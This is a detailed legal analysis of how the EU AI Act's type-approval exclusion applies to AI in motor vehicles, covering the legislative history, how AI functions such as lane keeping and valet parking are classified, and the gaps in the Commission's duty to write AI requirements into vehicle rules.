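# Motor vehicles under the EU AI Act and the type-approval exclusion

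## How vehicles are approved and why the AI Act set them apart

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers products from recruitment software to medical devices and puts its heaviest duties on AI that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Safety-related AI in motor vehicles is classed as high-risk but exempt from almost all of the Act's provisions, because vehicles already need type-approval, in which a public authority certifies that a model meets EU rules before the manufacturer can sell it in the EU. Instead of applying the Act's requirements for high-risk AI directly to vehicles, the EU requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) reworded the exclusion in July 2026 but kept this basic arrangement.

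### Type-approval step by step

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out the approval procedure for cars, vans, lorries, buses and their trailers. In the version of 1 July 2024, the procedure works as follows.

The manufacturer applies to one approval authority (the national body that grants type-approvals) in one Member State. It submits a folder of data, drawings and photographs describing the type (a group of vehicles that share certain design features). It must also declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for the same type, so a company that fails in one country cannot simply try the next. The manufacturer can seek approval of the whole vehicle in a single operation, or first obtain separate certificates for systems and components.

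A technical service, which is a laboratory or assessment body designated by the approval authority, then tests the vehicles. The vehicles it tests must be representative of the type. Computer simulation can replace some physical tests if the manufacturer requests it and the authority agrees. Article 25(4) is the important provision for AI because it gives the authority and the technical service whatever access to the vehicle's software and algorithms they consider necessary. They can also demand documents on how the manufacturer developed a system and what its algorithms do.

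If the type passes and the manufacturer has adequate arrangements for keeping production in line with it, the authority issues a certificate. However, the authority must refuse approval if the type presents a serious risk to safety, even if it meets every applicable requirement. This gives the authority some room to respond to a hazard in new software that no written rule yet covers. When it refuses approval for this reason, it must send its reasons and evidence to the Commission and the other national authorities.

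Once one Member State approves a vehicle type, the manufacturer can sell vehicles of that type throughout the EU. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds to the approved type, and other Member States can block the sale or registration of compliant vehicles only through the regulation's safeguard procedures.

After the first sale, the authority continues to check whether vehicles leaving the factory match the approved type, which is called "conformity of production". It does this at least once every three years unless a more specific law sets another interval. The manufacturer must report any change to the particulars on file, including changes caused by a software update, and the authority decides whether the change needs new paperwork, new tests or an entirely new approval.

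Separate market surveillance authorities check vehicles already on sale. Each country must run at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered the year before, with a minimum of five. A country with two million registrations must therefore run at least 50 tests a year. At least ten of those 50 must cover emissions, leaving at most 40 for everything else, including driving software. That is not many, but the authorities also have access to software and algorithms. The Commission runs its own tests too, and cannot use the technical service that did the original approval test to carry them out.

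A manufacturer that discovers a non-compliant vehicle must immediately fix it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the manufacturer does too little, national authorities can impose restrictions or a recall. They notify the other Member States, which must take similar measures unless someone objects within a month, in which case the Commission decides. Owners pay nothing for the repair. If the fault lies in the technical rules rather than the vehicle, the Commission must propose changes to the rules.

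Member States set their own penalties for offences such as falsifying test results or withholding data that could lead to a recall. When the Commission orders corrective measures at EU level, it can also impose fines of up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, system, component or separate technical unit. The maximum fine for a defect in 10,000 cars would be €300 million. The Commission cannot add its fine to a national penalty for the same infringement.

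### The four vehicle laws

The AI Act's exclusion refers to four laws on road, farm and forestry vehicles, which the European Union's *Annex I* to the Act lists by name:

- Regulation 2018/858 covers motor vehicles with at least four wheels and a top design speed above 25 km/h (cars, vans, lorries and buses) and their trailers. It contains the procedure described above.
- Regulation 2019/2144, often called the General Safety Regulation, sets safety requirements that those same vehicles must meet to gain approval. It protects occupants, pedestrians and cyclists, and it is also the basis for EU rules on automated driving.
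- Regulation 167/2013 covers agricultural and forestry vehicles, such as tractors.
- Regulation 168/2013 covers two- and three-wheel vehicles and quadricycles, which are light four-wheelers.

Much of the technical detail comes from further acts, and often from UN Regulations, which are vehicle standards that governments adopt in a United Nations forum called WP.29. EU law makes many of these standards binding or accepts them as equivalent to its own rules.

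### Where vehicles fit in the AI Act

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices and allows high-risk systems on the market only if they meet mandatory requirements. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its original proposal described these requirements as covering data quality, documentation and traceability, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Some other systems carry lighter transparency duties, such as telling people that they are interacting with a machine, and most remaining AI faces few or no obligations.

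An AI system can be high-risk because of its use, as in recruitment, or because of the product it belongs to. Annex I divides EU product laws into two lists, and whether the AI Act applies largely depends on which list includes the law covering the product.

The eleven laws in Section A cover products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. They set general requirements and leave the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. A manufacturer that follows the standard can normally presume that it meets the law. The AI Act fits into this system fairly easily because its own requirements are just as general and also rely on standards. The Commission planned for assessors to check the AI Act's requirements during the assessment that the product needed anyway.

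Vehicle law, which is in Section B, is by contrast what the Commission calls "Old Approach" legislation, meaning that the legislation itself contains the technical detail. A car complies by meeting the requirements of each act listed in an annex to Regulation 2018/858, and these acts have their own tests and limit values. A general duty, such as achieving an appropriate level of accuracy, does not obviously fit this system until somebody turns it into a test that a technical service can run.

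Drafting style explains the original division better than the current one. In 2021 the Commission used machinery as its model of a Section A product, but the Digital Omnibus has since moved machinery to Section B, alongside vehicles, aviation, rail and marine equipment. Section B now lists sectors that legislators chose to treat separately, regardless of how their laws are written.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

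The car industry asked for separate treatment before the AI Act was proposed. In a December 2020 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, the European association of automotive suppliers (CLEPA) supported a general AI law limited to high-risk uses, by which it meant AI that could cause injury or death. But it wanted the technical requirements for vehicles to stay within the existing approval framework, with no second round of certification, testing or market surveillance. It also asked the EU to accept future UN rules on automated driving as valid AI requirements.

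CLEPA also argued, more substantively, that because a machine-learning system's reasoning can be hard to follow, regulators should define acceptable safety and test for it, without requiring companies to disclose their algorithms in full. If the tests are good enough, whether an automated car made the right decision matters more than why it made it. This approach fits the way type-approval already works, but it depends heavily on the choice of test scenarios, because a system can pass all of them and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to include.

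The carmakers' association ACEA took a similar position while the Commission was still preparing its proposal. Connected Automated Driving's *Position Paper*, which summarises ACEA's document, says ACEA wanted a proportionate and flexible framework. In *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles*, the technology lawyer Lölfing quotes ACEA as favouring a "sectoral and light-touch approach".

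The Commission published its proposal, COM(2021)206, on 21 April 2021. Article 2(2) disapplied everything except a review clause for high-risk AI in products covered by eight listed laws, including all four vehicle laws. The Commission wrote in its memorandum that the proposal "would not directly apply" to cars and aviation, though later sectoral rules would have to take the high-risk requirements into account. It said it was working through existing product safety laws in general, including those on toys and machinery, "to ensure consistency, avoid duplications and minimise additional burdens". The memorandum contains no separate finding that type-approval already dealt adequately with the risks of AI in cars.

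The duplication argument is strong for procedure but weaker for substantive requirements. Certifying one braking system twice, with separate testers and surveillance authorities, would be expensive and could produce contradictory results. However, Regulation 2018/858 gives authorities access to algorithms but does not itself specify how a manufacturer should select training data or check it for gaps. An AI Act requirement on training data would not duplicate vehicle law where vehicle law has no such rule.

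The trade publication Just Auto reported that CLEPA welcomed the proposal as a step in the right direction. In its response, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, CLEPA urged Parliament and the Council to support the Commission's approach. Lölfing later wrote that the Commission had "followed the calls" of industry bodies such as ACEA. The order of events is consistent with that description but does not show that lobbying caused the exclusion. The same clause covered trains, ships' equipment and aircraft, and the difference in legal structure would have given the Commission a reason to write it even if ACEA had not asked for it.

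In Parliament, Josianne Cutajar, who drafted the transport committee's position, wanted to go further. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022), dated 29 March, proposed that transport legislation "should prevail over this Regulation". Her amendments kept the exclusion but added "if required" to the recital on amending the sectoral laws, which would have weakened even the indirect route by which AI requirements were to reach vehicles. Cutajar described her general approach as giving the transport sector a voice, so the draft is poor evidence of what consumer or road-safety groups wanted from the Act.

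ACEA later joined thirteen other industry organisations in urging Parliament to stay close to the Commission's text and avoid overlap with existing law. Their appeal concerned the AI Act as a whole and did not single out vehicles, according to Mangin's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*.

By the summer of 2023 Parliament had settled its position. The German automotive association VDA, which had more than 650 manufacturers and suppliers as members, responded to the planned rules in a press release of 17 July, *European AI Act threatens to complicate development and application of AI* (2023). It warned that the car industry was exempt but that the rules were due to return through the regulation on vehicle approval. VDA welcomed a dedicated legal act for vehicles that would refer to existing standards, but it complained that the process involved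 "a lot of bureaucracy" and left companies in great uncertainty until the rules were defined precisely.

The association went into more detail in VDA's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a position paper of the same month. It backed the exclusion, wanted any AI requirements built into type-approval, and expected the transfer to demand "high resource expenditure". Several of its objections make sense only on the assumption that the requirements would arrive more or less intact:

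- **Classification.** VDA feared that the Act's definitions could make every AI system in and around a vehicle high-risk. It wanted to count only systems whose failure endangers people directly. A voice assistant that talks nonsense and distracts the driver would not qualify.
- **Human oversight.** A duty to let people oversee the system could interfere with emergency braking, and makes little sense for automated driving functions designed to free the driver from constant monitoring.
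- **Data.** VDA considered parts of the Act's rules on training data impossible to meet for most AI systems and wanted to turn them into recommendations.
- **Testing capacity.** It doubted that existing test organisations had the resources to assess AI in vehicles, and suggested independent inspection bodies inside companies.

The argument about oversight seems the strongest, because a driver cannot usefully supervise a braking decision that takes a fraction of a second. The request to downgrade the data rules is harder to justify on safety grounds. A perception system trained on too few examples of wheelchair users, for instance, may fail to recognise them, and a short series of track tests could easily miss the problem.

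Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in 2024 with the exclusion in place. The final text moved the list of laws from Article 2(2) to Section B of Annex I and kept the Commission's duty to take the high-risk requirements into account in future vehicle rules. The carmakers and suppliers got the structure they wanted, but not the precise rules VDA had asked for, because the Act left the Commission to work out what each requirement should mean for a vehicle.

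## Which AI in a vehicle the exclusion covers

The exclusion covers AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), the rule for AI in regulated products, and that relate to a product under one of the Section B laws. It applies whether a carmaker or a software supplier makes the system, so a supplier's AI that steers a car is covered. A carmaker's AI for screening job applicants is not covered, because recruitment is high-risk under a different rule (Article 6(2) and Annex III). In-car AI that is not high-risk also falls outside the exclusion, so the rest of the Act applies to it in the normal way.

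### Article 2(2) before and after July 2026

*Article 2*, a page in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, contains both versions of the provision. Under the 2024 text, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 applied to the excluded systems. Articles 102 to 109 amend other EU laws, including the four vehicle laws, and Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act. Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings where companies develop and test AI before selling it), also applied, but only to the extent that the sectoral law had integrated the high-risk requirements.

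The version in force since 27 July 2026 leaves Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 applying. It made three changes:

- Article 60a is new and lets Member States allow real-world testing of these systems outside sandboxes.
- Articles 110 and 111 now apply as well. Article 110 amends the EU law on collective consumer lawsuits. Article 111 contains transitional rules for AI already on the market, which have little to postpone for vehicles because the main high-risk duties do not apply to them anyway.
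- Articles 58 and 59, which set out how sandboxes operate and when companies may reuse personal data in them, have joined Article 57 under the same condition.

None of this makes a carmaker's driving software subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The amendments mostly concern testing, and the sandbox provisions still depend on vehicle law first incorporating those requirements.

### The Article 6(1) test

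The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed official reading of Article 6(1). The Commission opened a consultation on the draft on 19 May 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), and later extended it to 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one as of early December.

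The draft therefore predates the July amendments and quotes the old definition of a safety component and the old Article 2(2). William Fry notes, however, that it already uses the postponed application dates. Even the final guidelines will not be law, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to use them as a starting point.

The first question is whether the software is an AI system. The Act's definition requires a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions. A neural network that recognises pedestrians clearly qualifies, but a controller that only carries out rules engineers wrote probably does not, in which case only vehicle law applies and not the AI Act.

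The second step is to determine whether the system is itself a product under a listed law or is intended as a safety component of such a product. The Commission writes that a software update, an add-on or a remote service can qualify, as well as AI built into the car. Some systems and components are certified separately under vehicle law, so an automated driving system could arguably count as a product in its own right, but it would be a safety component in any case.

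The third step is to ask whether the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which someone other than the manufacturer checks it before sale. For a safety component, the product is the whole vehicle, so the component does not need its own certificate.

The draft guidelines' explanation of this condition doesn't suit vehicles well. The Commission relies on standard assessment procedures, labelled A to H, that the Section A laws draw on. In most of them, a notified body (an assessor designated under EU law) examines the product or its production. Vehicles go to an approval authority and a technical service instead, and the Commission doesn't mention type-approval in this part of the draft.

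Type-approval almost certainly still counts under Article 6(1). The Commission applies its method to every sector in Annex I, treats "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale as the decisive factor, and accepts "equivalent mechanisms" to third-party assessment. Article 2(2) supports this reading even more strongly. If type-approval did not count, no AI in a car could be high-risk under Article 6(1), and the exclusion for vehicles would have no effect.

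Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the draft interprets this third step broadly and covers more products than businesses may have assumed. The broad interpretation matters to manufacturers such as toymakers, who can sometimes assess their own products by following harmonised standards, but makes little difference to carmakers, who always need a certificate from an authority.

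A new Article 6(1c) narrows the step slightly. A product fails this step if it needs outside assessment only because of a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as harmless radio interference. Whole vehicles need approval for safety reasons, so they still pass. An electronic accessory that needed approval only because of interference might not pass.

### What counts as a safety component

Most of the difficulty lies in the second step. The 2024 Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property, but it did not define "safety function". Legislators explained in the recitals to the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that the unclear wording could lead to too many systems being classified as high-risk.

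The new Article 3(14) keeps both parts of the definition and adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system can therefore qualify as a safety component because of its purpose or because of the consequences of its failure.

The provider largely controls the outcome of the purpose test, because the intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documentation and marketing. It has much less control over the outcome of the failure test. The European Commission lists wrong outputs, loss of function, gradual drift and late responses as possible failures, and treats the system's architecture as evidence of their effects. The danger must be more than theoretical, and inconvenience and purely financial loss do not count.

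Under Article 6(1a), another addition, AI is not a safety component if it serves solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b), also added, overrides this where the system's failure would endanger health and safety. The override is essential for cars because Article 6(1a) lists "automation", and a carmaker could otherwise try to present a self-driving function as automation for the driver's comfort.

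Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, which leaves a gap. Suppose a parking aid could scratch another car but could not realistically hurt anyone. It appears that the parking aid meets the general definition, but that Article 6(1a) excludes it as a convenience and Article 6(1b) does not bring it back in. The draft guidelines don't address this case because they predate both paragraphs. The gap is probably minor, since most systems that can hit a parked car can also hit a person.

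VDA's fear in 2023 that every AI system in and around a vehicle could become high-risk now looks exaggerated. When the narrower definition takes a system out of the high-risk category, this simply removes duties if the system is in a Section A product, but in a car it has the odd effect of also ending the exclusion and putting the system back under the rest of the Act. The rest of the Act imposes few duties on most AI that is not high-risk.

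### Sorting the AI in one car

The table gives the likely result for each of five AI functions in a car and separates the Commission's own view from inference.

| System | Safety component? | Within the exclusion? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Yes | Yes | European Commission's own example for the safety component step; inference for type-approval |
| Driver distraction warning | Yes, by purpose | Yes | Inference from the Commission's list of safety functions |
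| Automated valet parking | Yes, by failure | Very likely | Inference from Article 6(1b) and the lane example |
| Voice assistant | No, unless it controls something safety-relevant | No | Inference from Article 6(1a) |
| Charging optimiser | No, unless its failure could cause a fire or similar danger | No | Inference from the Commission's gas and heating examples |

**Lane keeping** is the only one of the five that the Commission discusses directly. In its example, a provider offers lane assistance merely to improve the user's experience. The system may still be a safety component, because it could steer unexpectedly and cause a collision. Many manufacturers sell lane keeping as a way to prevent accidents, in which case it also meets the purpose test.

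**The distraction warning** qualifies even though it does not control the steering or brakes, because it exists to prevent crashes and the Commission's list of preventive functions includes detecting situations that may lead to physical harm. If the same camera is also used to infer the driver's emotions, that use falls under a separate entry in Annex III for emotion recognition. The Digital Omnibus sets the assessment procedure for cases where Annex III overlaps with a Section A law, but it has no matching rule for Section B. On a literal reading of Article 2(2), the Annex III duties would still not apply, though an authority might reasonably object that those duties protect privacy and other rights that type-approval was not designed to protect.

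**Automated valet parking** is hard to classify. The car drives itself to a parking space with nobody inside, which saves the owner time and is not meant to make anyone safer. Based on purpose alone, it seems to be a convenience that Article 6(1a) removes, but Article 6(1b) should bring it back in because a car that fails to notice a pedestrian in a garage can injure or kill. The Commission's example of lane assistance is closely parallel, as it also involves a convenience that becomes dangerous when it fails.

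A manufacturer could reply that the car moves at walking pace and that a separate emergency brake would stop it if the parking system made a mistake. The draft gives this argument some support, because the Commission assesses danger in the context of the product and its architecture. But relying on it would be risky, because the manufacturer would need to show that the brake works when the parking system fails, including when the same dirty sensor or blind spot affects both.

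Some valet parking systems place the sensors and planning software in the garage, and the car follows their instructions. The Commission's point about remote services suggests that this software could still qualify, but it is less obvious that a computer in a building is a component of a vehicle. If the software does not qualify, the garage operator or its supplier might need to look for a different product law, or might find that Article 6(1) does not apply at all.

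A car's voice assistant does not seem to be a safety component if it only answers questions and plays music, since the Commission says that AI recommending music in a connected toy is not one. A silly answer might distract the driver, but that danger is rather remote. The classification could change if the assistant can switch off the headlights or tell the driving system to change lanes.

Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* reports that authorities may treat interconnected AI systems as one system for classification, so that a company cannot avoid high-risk status by dividing its product into modules. In a car, this rule against avoidance could end up removing duties. If a linked assistant and driving system counted as one high-risk system, the exclusion would cover the assistant too. The final guidelines would ideally address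 this, as carmakers increasingly run many functions on shared computers.

**The charging optimiser** chooses the cheapest hours to charge the battery. If it fails, the owner pays more or finds the car half charged. In the Commission's household examples, AI that schedules heating to save energy is not a safety component, but AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is one if a malfunction could cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide. Similarly, a charging optimiser that also controlled the battery's current or temperature could be a safety component if its failure might start a fire.

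### Why the more dangerous system has fewer AI Act duties

The exclusion seems backwards at first because it exempts lane keeping from almost all of the AI Act, even though a lane-keeping error can kill someone. The Act still applies to a voice assistant, whose likely mistakes are minor, such as playing the wrong song.

Type-approval governs lane keeping, while the AI Act imposes no comparable check on the voice assistant. Under the two laws together, lane keeping is more heavily regulated than the voice assistant.

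This answers the comparison with the voice assistant well, but it answers a comparison with a Section A product less completely. AI that guides a surgical robot will have to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act's requirements on, for example, training data and human oversight. Lane keeping is subject only to vehicle law, so the public loses protection wherever vehicle law lacks an equivalent rule. In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, as given in the Future of Life Institute's text, legislators accepted that sectoral laws would incorporate corresponding requirements only "in due course", which implies that the work was unfinished in July 2026.

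### The position until August 2028

Article 6(1) will not apply to Annex I products until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The delay applies to all of Annex I, although carmakers were not waiting for those standards to sell cars.

The exclusion covers systems "classified as high-risk" under Article 6(1), but it is unclear whether any system can be classified that way before Article 6(1) applies. If none can, the exclusion has no effect yet, and lane keeping is for now subject to whichever general provisions of the Act are already in force. Alternatively, the phrase may describe the kind of system that Article 6(1) identifies, in which case the exclusion already has effect.

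The second reading seems better. The Act uses the same kind of phrase when it sets the 2028 start date, where it must describe systems that the rule does not yet apply to. It would also be strange for more of the Act to apply to lane keeping before 2028 than afterwards. But neither the amended text nor the Commission's draft on Annex I products settles the point. The choice makes fairly little practical difference, because on either reading the high-risk requirements do not apply to these products before August 2028.

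The delay does not affect the amendments to vehicle law in Articles 102 to 110, which have applied since 27 July 2026 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amendment for tractors, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, refers to AI systems that are "safety components" under the Act and does not require them to be high-risk under Article 6(1). The Commission can therefore start writing AI requirements into tractor rules without waiting for 2028.

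## How the AI Act's requirements are meant to enter vehicle law

The AI Act adds one sentence about AI to each of the four vehicle laws. The wording is almost the same in *Article 103*, *Article 107* and *Article 109* (European Commission, online edition of the Act) and *Article 104 Amendment to Regulation (EU) No 168/2013* (European Union, 2024). The added sentences apply when the Commission uses its existing power to write detailed vehicle rules. If those rules concern AI systems that are safety components, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account".

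| AI Act article | Law and power | What the power is for | Type of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | Regulation 167/2013, Article 17(5) | Functional safety requirements for tractors and other farm and forestry vehicles | Delegated |
| 104 | Regulation 168/2013, Article 22(5) | Functional safety requirements for two- and three-wheelers and quadricycles | Delegated |
| 107 | Regulation 2018/858, Article 5(3) | Updating the list of acts that cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers must satisfy for approval | Delegated |
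| 109 | Regulation 2019/2144, Article 11(2) | Technical specifications and approval procedures for automated vehicles | Implementing |

A delegated act supplements or amends a law, and Parliament or the Council can block it. An implementing act sets uniform technical details, and a committee of national representatives votes on the draft first. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, the Commission cannot adopt its rules on automated vehicles if that committee delivers no opinion.

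Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set out the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 8 is the general duty to comply with the others. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9), use suitable training and test data (Article 10), keep technical documentation (Article 11), build in automatic logging (Article 12) and supply clear instructions (Article 13). People must be able to oversee the system (Article 14), and it must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose (Article 15).

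### What "taken into account" requires

Article 109 binds only the Commission, so a carmaker cannot breach it, and an approval authority cannot refuse a certificate because a car falls short of the AI Act's rules on training data. The Act's requirements affect carmakers and approval authorities only through what the Commission writes into vehicle rules.

The word "shall" means that the Commission must consider the requirements but does not have to adopt them. It could examine human oversight, conclude that it makes little sense for a car without a driver, and leave it out. The duty also has no deadline, because it arises only when the Commission adopts an act under one of the four powers. Regulation 2019/2144 obliges the Commission to write rules for automated vehicles, but it sets no date for any AI content.

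Recital 49 of the AI Act, which explains the amendments, gives the Commission further discretion. The Commission should adapt the requirements to each sector's technology and rules without interfering with the bodies that already assess products and enforce the law. Creating a separate AI certifier for cars would therefore go against the recital.

A court could probably review whether the Commission considered the requirements and gave adequate reasons. It would be much less likely to overrule the Commission on what a requirement should mean for a braking system, since EU courts generally give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions. If the Commission adopted rules for a machine-learning driving system and had no record of considering Articles 8 to 15, it would have difficulty defending them. A few paragraphs of reasoning in the preparatory documents might be enough to prevent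 this.

Member States, Parliament and the Council can challenge a Commission act without showing that it affects them directly, but a road-safety group would usually struggle to bring a case. If the Commission adopts nothing, there is no act to challenge. A claim that it unlawfully failed to act would require a duty to act, and the four amendments do not impose one.

### Machinery has a deadline and vehicles do not

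In 2026, the Digital Omnibus moved machinery into Section B on much stricter terms. In the Future of Life Institute's text of the law, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" that add AI requirements to the machinery regulation. Those acts must reflect the relevant high-risk requirements, provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and apply by 2 August 2028.

The vehicle amendments refer only to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. The machinery acts must also reflect its provisions on quality management, the keeping of logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Vehicle law has its own rules on several of these subjects, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

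Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the standards written for the AI Act is presumed to comply, but vehicle law has no equivalent provision.

Legislators explained the machinery deadline as a way to avoid a legal gap. Machinery was leaving Section A, where the high-risk requirements would have applied directly from August 2028, so without new rules the public would have lost protection provided for in the 2024 Act. Vehicles were treated differently because they were never in Section A, but the age of the gap in vehicle law does not make it less harmful to pedestrians.

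Recital 27 of the Omnibus states an expectation that sectoral laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course", and it makes no exception for vehicles. This sounds more ambitious, but a recital cannot create an obligation that the articles lack, and this one exists to justify a new article on real-world testing. It is mainly useful as an aid to interpretation. If the Commission argued that the law required only a quick look at the requirements, an opponent could reply that legislators expected the sectoral laws to include them.

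The Omnibus also corrected the equivalent duty for aviation by attaching it to seven more articles of the aviation law, so that future aviation rules would fully cover the requirements. Legislators made no such correction for vehicles, although the vehicle amendments also have gaps.

### The powers that the amendments miss

Article 109 attaches the duty to a single power in Regulation 2019/2144, the one for automated vehicles. The same regulation gives the Commission several other powers over systems that may well use AI:

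- Article 6(6) covers speed assistance, drowsiness and distraction warnings, reversing detection and event data recorders.
- Article 7(6) covers emergency braking and emergency lane keeping in cars and vans.
- Article 9(7) covers emergency braking, lane departure warnings and the detection of nearby pedestrians and cyclists for buses and lorries.
- Articles 4(3), 4(6) and 4(7) let the Commission update the lists of applicable rules, including UN Regulations, and write approval procedures for them.

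The Commission set the technical requirements for distraction warnings in Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, adopted in July 2023, before the AI Act existed. They have applied to new vehicle types since July 2024 and to all new vehicles in ordinary series production since July 2026. If the Commission now rewrote them for a system that uses machine learning to judge where the driver is looking, Article 109 would not require it to consider the AI Act.

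The duty therefore covers driverless vehicles, which are still rare, but not the emergency braking and lane keeping systems that Regulation 2019/2144 makes compulsory in every new car. This distinction is hard to justify on safety grounds. Recital 49 refers to "any relevant delegated or implementing acts" under the vehicle laws, which suggests that legislators intended a broader duty, but the amendments name specific powers.

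These systems still have safeguards despite the missed powers. Under the European Union's regulation, distraction and drowsiness warnings must not continuously record or keep data beyond what they need. The system must delete the data immediately after processing, and no third party may have access to them. These rules are stricter on privacy than anything in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, but they do not require the manufacturer to check whether the camera works equally well for all drivers.

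The Commission could voluntarily consider the AI Act when it uses these powers. It must also report by 7 July 2027 on how well the safety systems work, including the error rate of speed assistance in real driving, and it can attach a legislative proposal that includes a fix.

### UN Regulations mostly bypass the duty

The EU takes part in votes at WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle standards, under a different procedure. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), dated 1 June, set out how the EU should vote on a large package of UN rules. Its legal basis is the EU treaties' procedure for taking positions in international bodies, not any of the four powers in the table, so the AI Act didn't require the Commission to consider the high-risk requirements when it recommended a vote. The proposal's memorandum cites safety, automation, emissions, trade and competitiveness as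 reasons to support the package, and doesn't mention the AI Act.

Once WP.29 adopts a UN Regulation, the UN notifies the parties, and the regulation enters into force unless enough of them object within six months. The EU then publishes it in its Official Journal. To make it compulsory for EU approval, the Commission can add it to the lists in Regulation 2019/2144 under Articles 4(3) and 4(6), and can also add its subject to the list in Regulation 2018/858 under Article 5(3). Of these powers, the duty to take the AI Act's requirements into account covers only the one in Article 5(3).

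So the duty can apply when a UN Regulation enters EU law, but only through one of the routes and only after the international negotiation is over. By then the Commission can hardly rewrite the text. It could decline to list the regulation, or it could add EU requirements alongside it, but either would undermine the common standard that manufacturers and the Commission want.

This matters even for automated driving. The Commission's own rules under Article 11(2) cover vehicles that need no driver. For automated vehicles that may still hand control back to a person, the Commission planned to rely on UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, through the list of compulsory UN rules. Article 109 was supposed to cover both kinds of vehicle, but some of the requirements have been set through that list, where Article 109 does not apply.

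### Two acts from March 2026

The Commission used two of the four powers in March 2026, both times for systems that probably contain AI.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March under Article 11(2), sets requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. Until then, driverless vehicles could be approved only in small series of at most 1,500 registrations per type a year. The new rules were a step towards approval in unlimited numbers, starting with parking. The car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, and tests include covering a sensor, cutting the wireless connection and placing objects that are hard for sensors to detect.

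*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), adopted on 23 March partly under Article 5(3), then opened unlimited-series approval to cars with valet parking and to cars with driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Carmakers do not have to fit driver control assistance systems, but those that do must follow the technical rules in UN Regulation No 171.

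The European Commission does not mention the AI Act in the parking rules or in its reasons for the approval changes. This was not a breach, because Articles 102 to 110 of the AI Act began to apply only on 27 July 2026. The omission is still a little discouraging, because the AI Act had been in force since August 2024 and the Commission knew that the duty was coming. The Commission may have considered the high-risk requirements internally, but the two acts do not show whether it did.

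The duty applies when the Commission adopts an act and does not require it to reopen older ones, so both March acts can stay as they are indefinitely. The duty's effect is better judged by how the Commission uses these powers after 27 July 2026, and whether it explains how it dealt with each requirement.

UN Regulation No 171 shows how easily a subject can escape the duty. The Commission brought it into unlimited-series approval using Article 5(3), a power the duty covers, but did so four months before the duty applied. In June 2026 the Commission backed amendments that would let the systems it covers start manoeuvres themselves on motorways without requiring the driver to keep hands on the wheel. A UN working party adopted further changes in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rule-making. If the EU adopts such changes by updating its list of UN rules, it may never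 need Article 5(3) again.

### How the driverless vehicle rules compare

The rules for driverless vehicles best show how far vehicle law falls short of the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. It predates the AI Act by two years, so any overlap comes from ordinary safety engineering. The table compares its performance and documentation rules, including the 2026 parking amendments, with five of the Act's high-risk requirements.

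| AI Act | Closest vehicle rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Hazard analysis, foreseeable misuse, safety over the vehicle's lifetime | Matched for physical safety, absent for most fundamental rights |
| Article 10, data | Description of data processing if the system keeps learning | Almost entirely absent |
| Article 12, logging | Recording of 17 kinds of event | Matched |
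| Article 14, human oversight | Stop request for passengers, remote operator where the design includes one | Partly matched |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Driving tests, fault tests, UN cybersecurity rules | Partly matched |

**Risk management.** The manufacturer must analyse hazards by working back from possible accidents to the design and forward from the design to possible accidents. The analysis covers misuse, tampering and failures of the remote operator. The European Union's text suggests a target of one death per ten million operating hours, though manufacturers can justify another measure. A fleet of 10,000 shuttles, each running 2,000 hours a year, would meet that target with two deaths a year. This is more concrete than Article 9, which requires an acceptable residual risk without suggesting a number. But Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights,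 while the vehicle rules address unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users.

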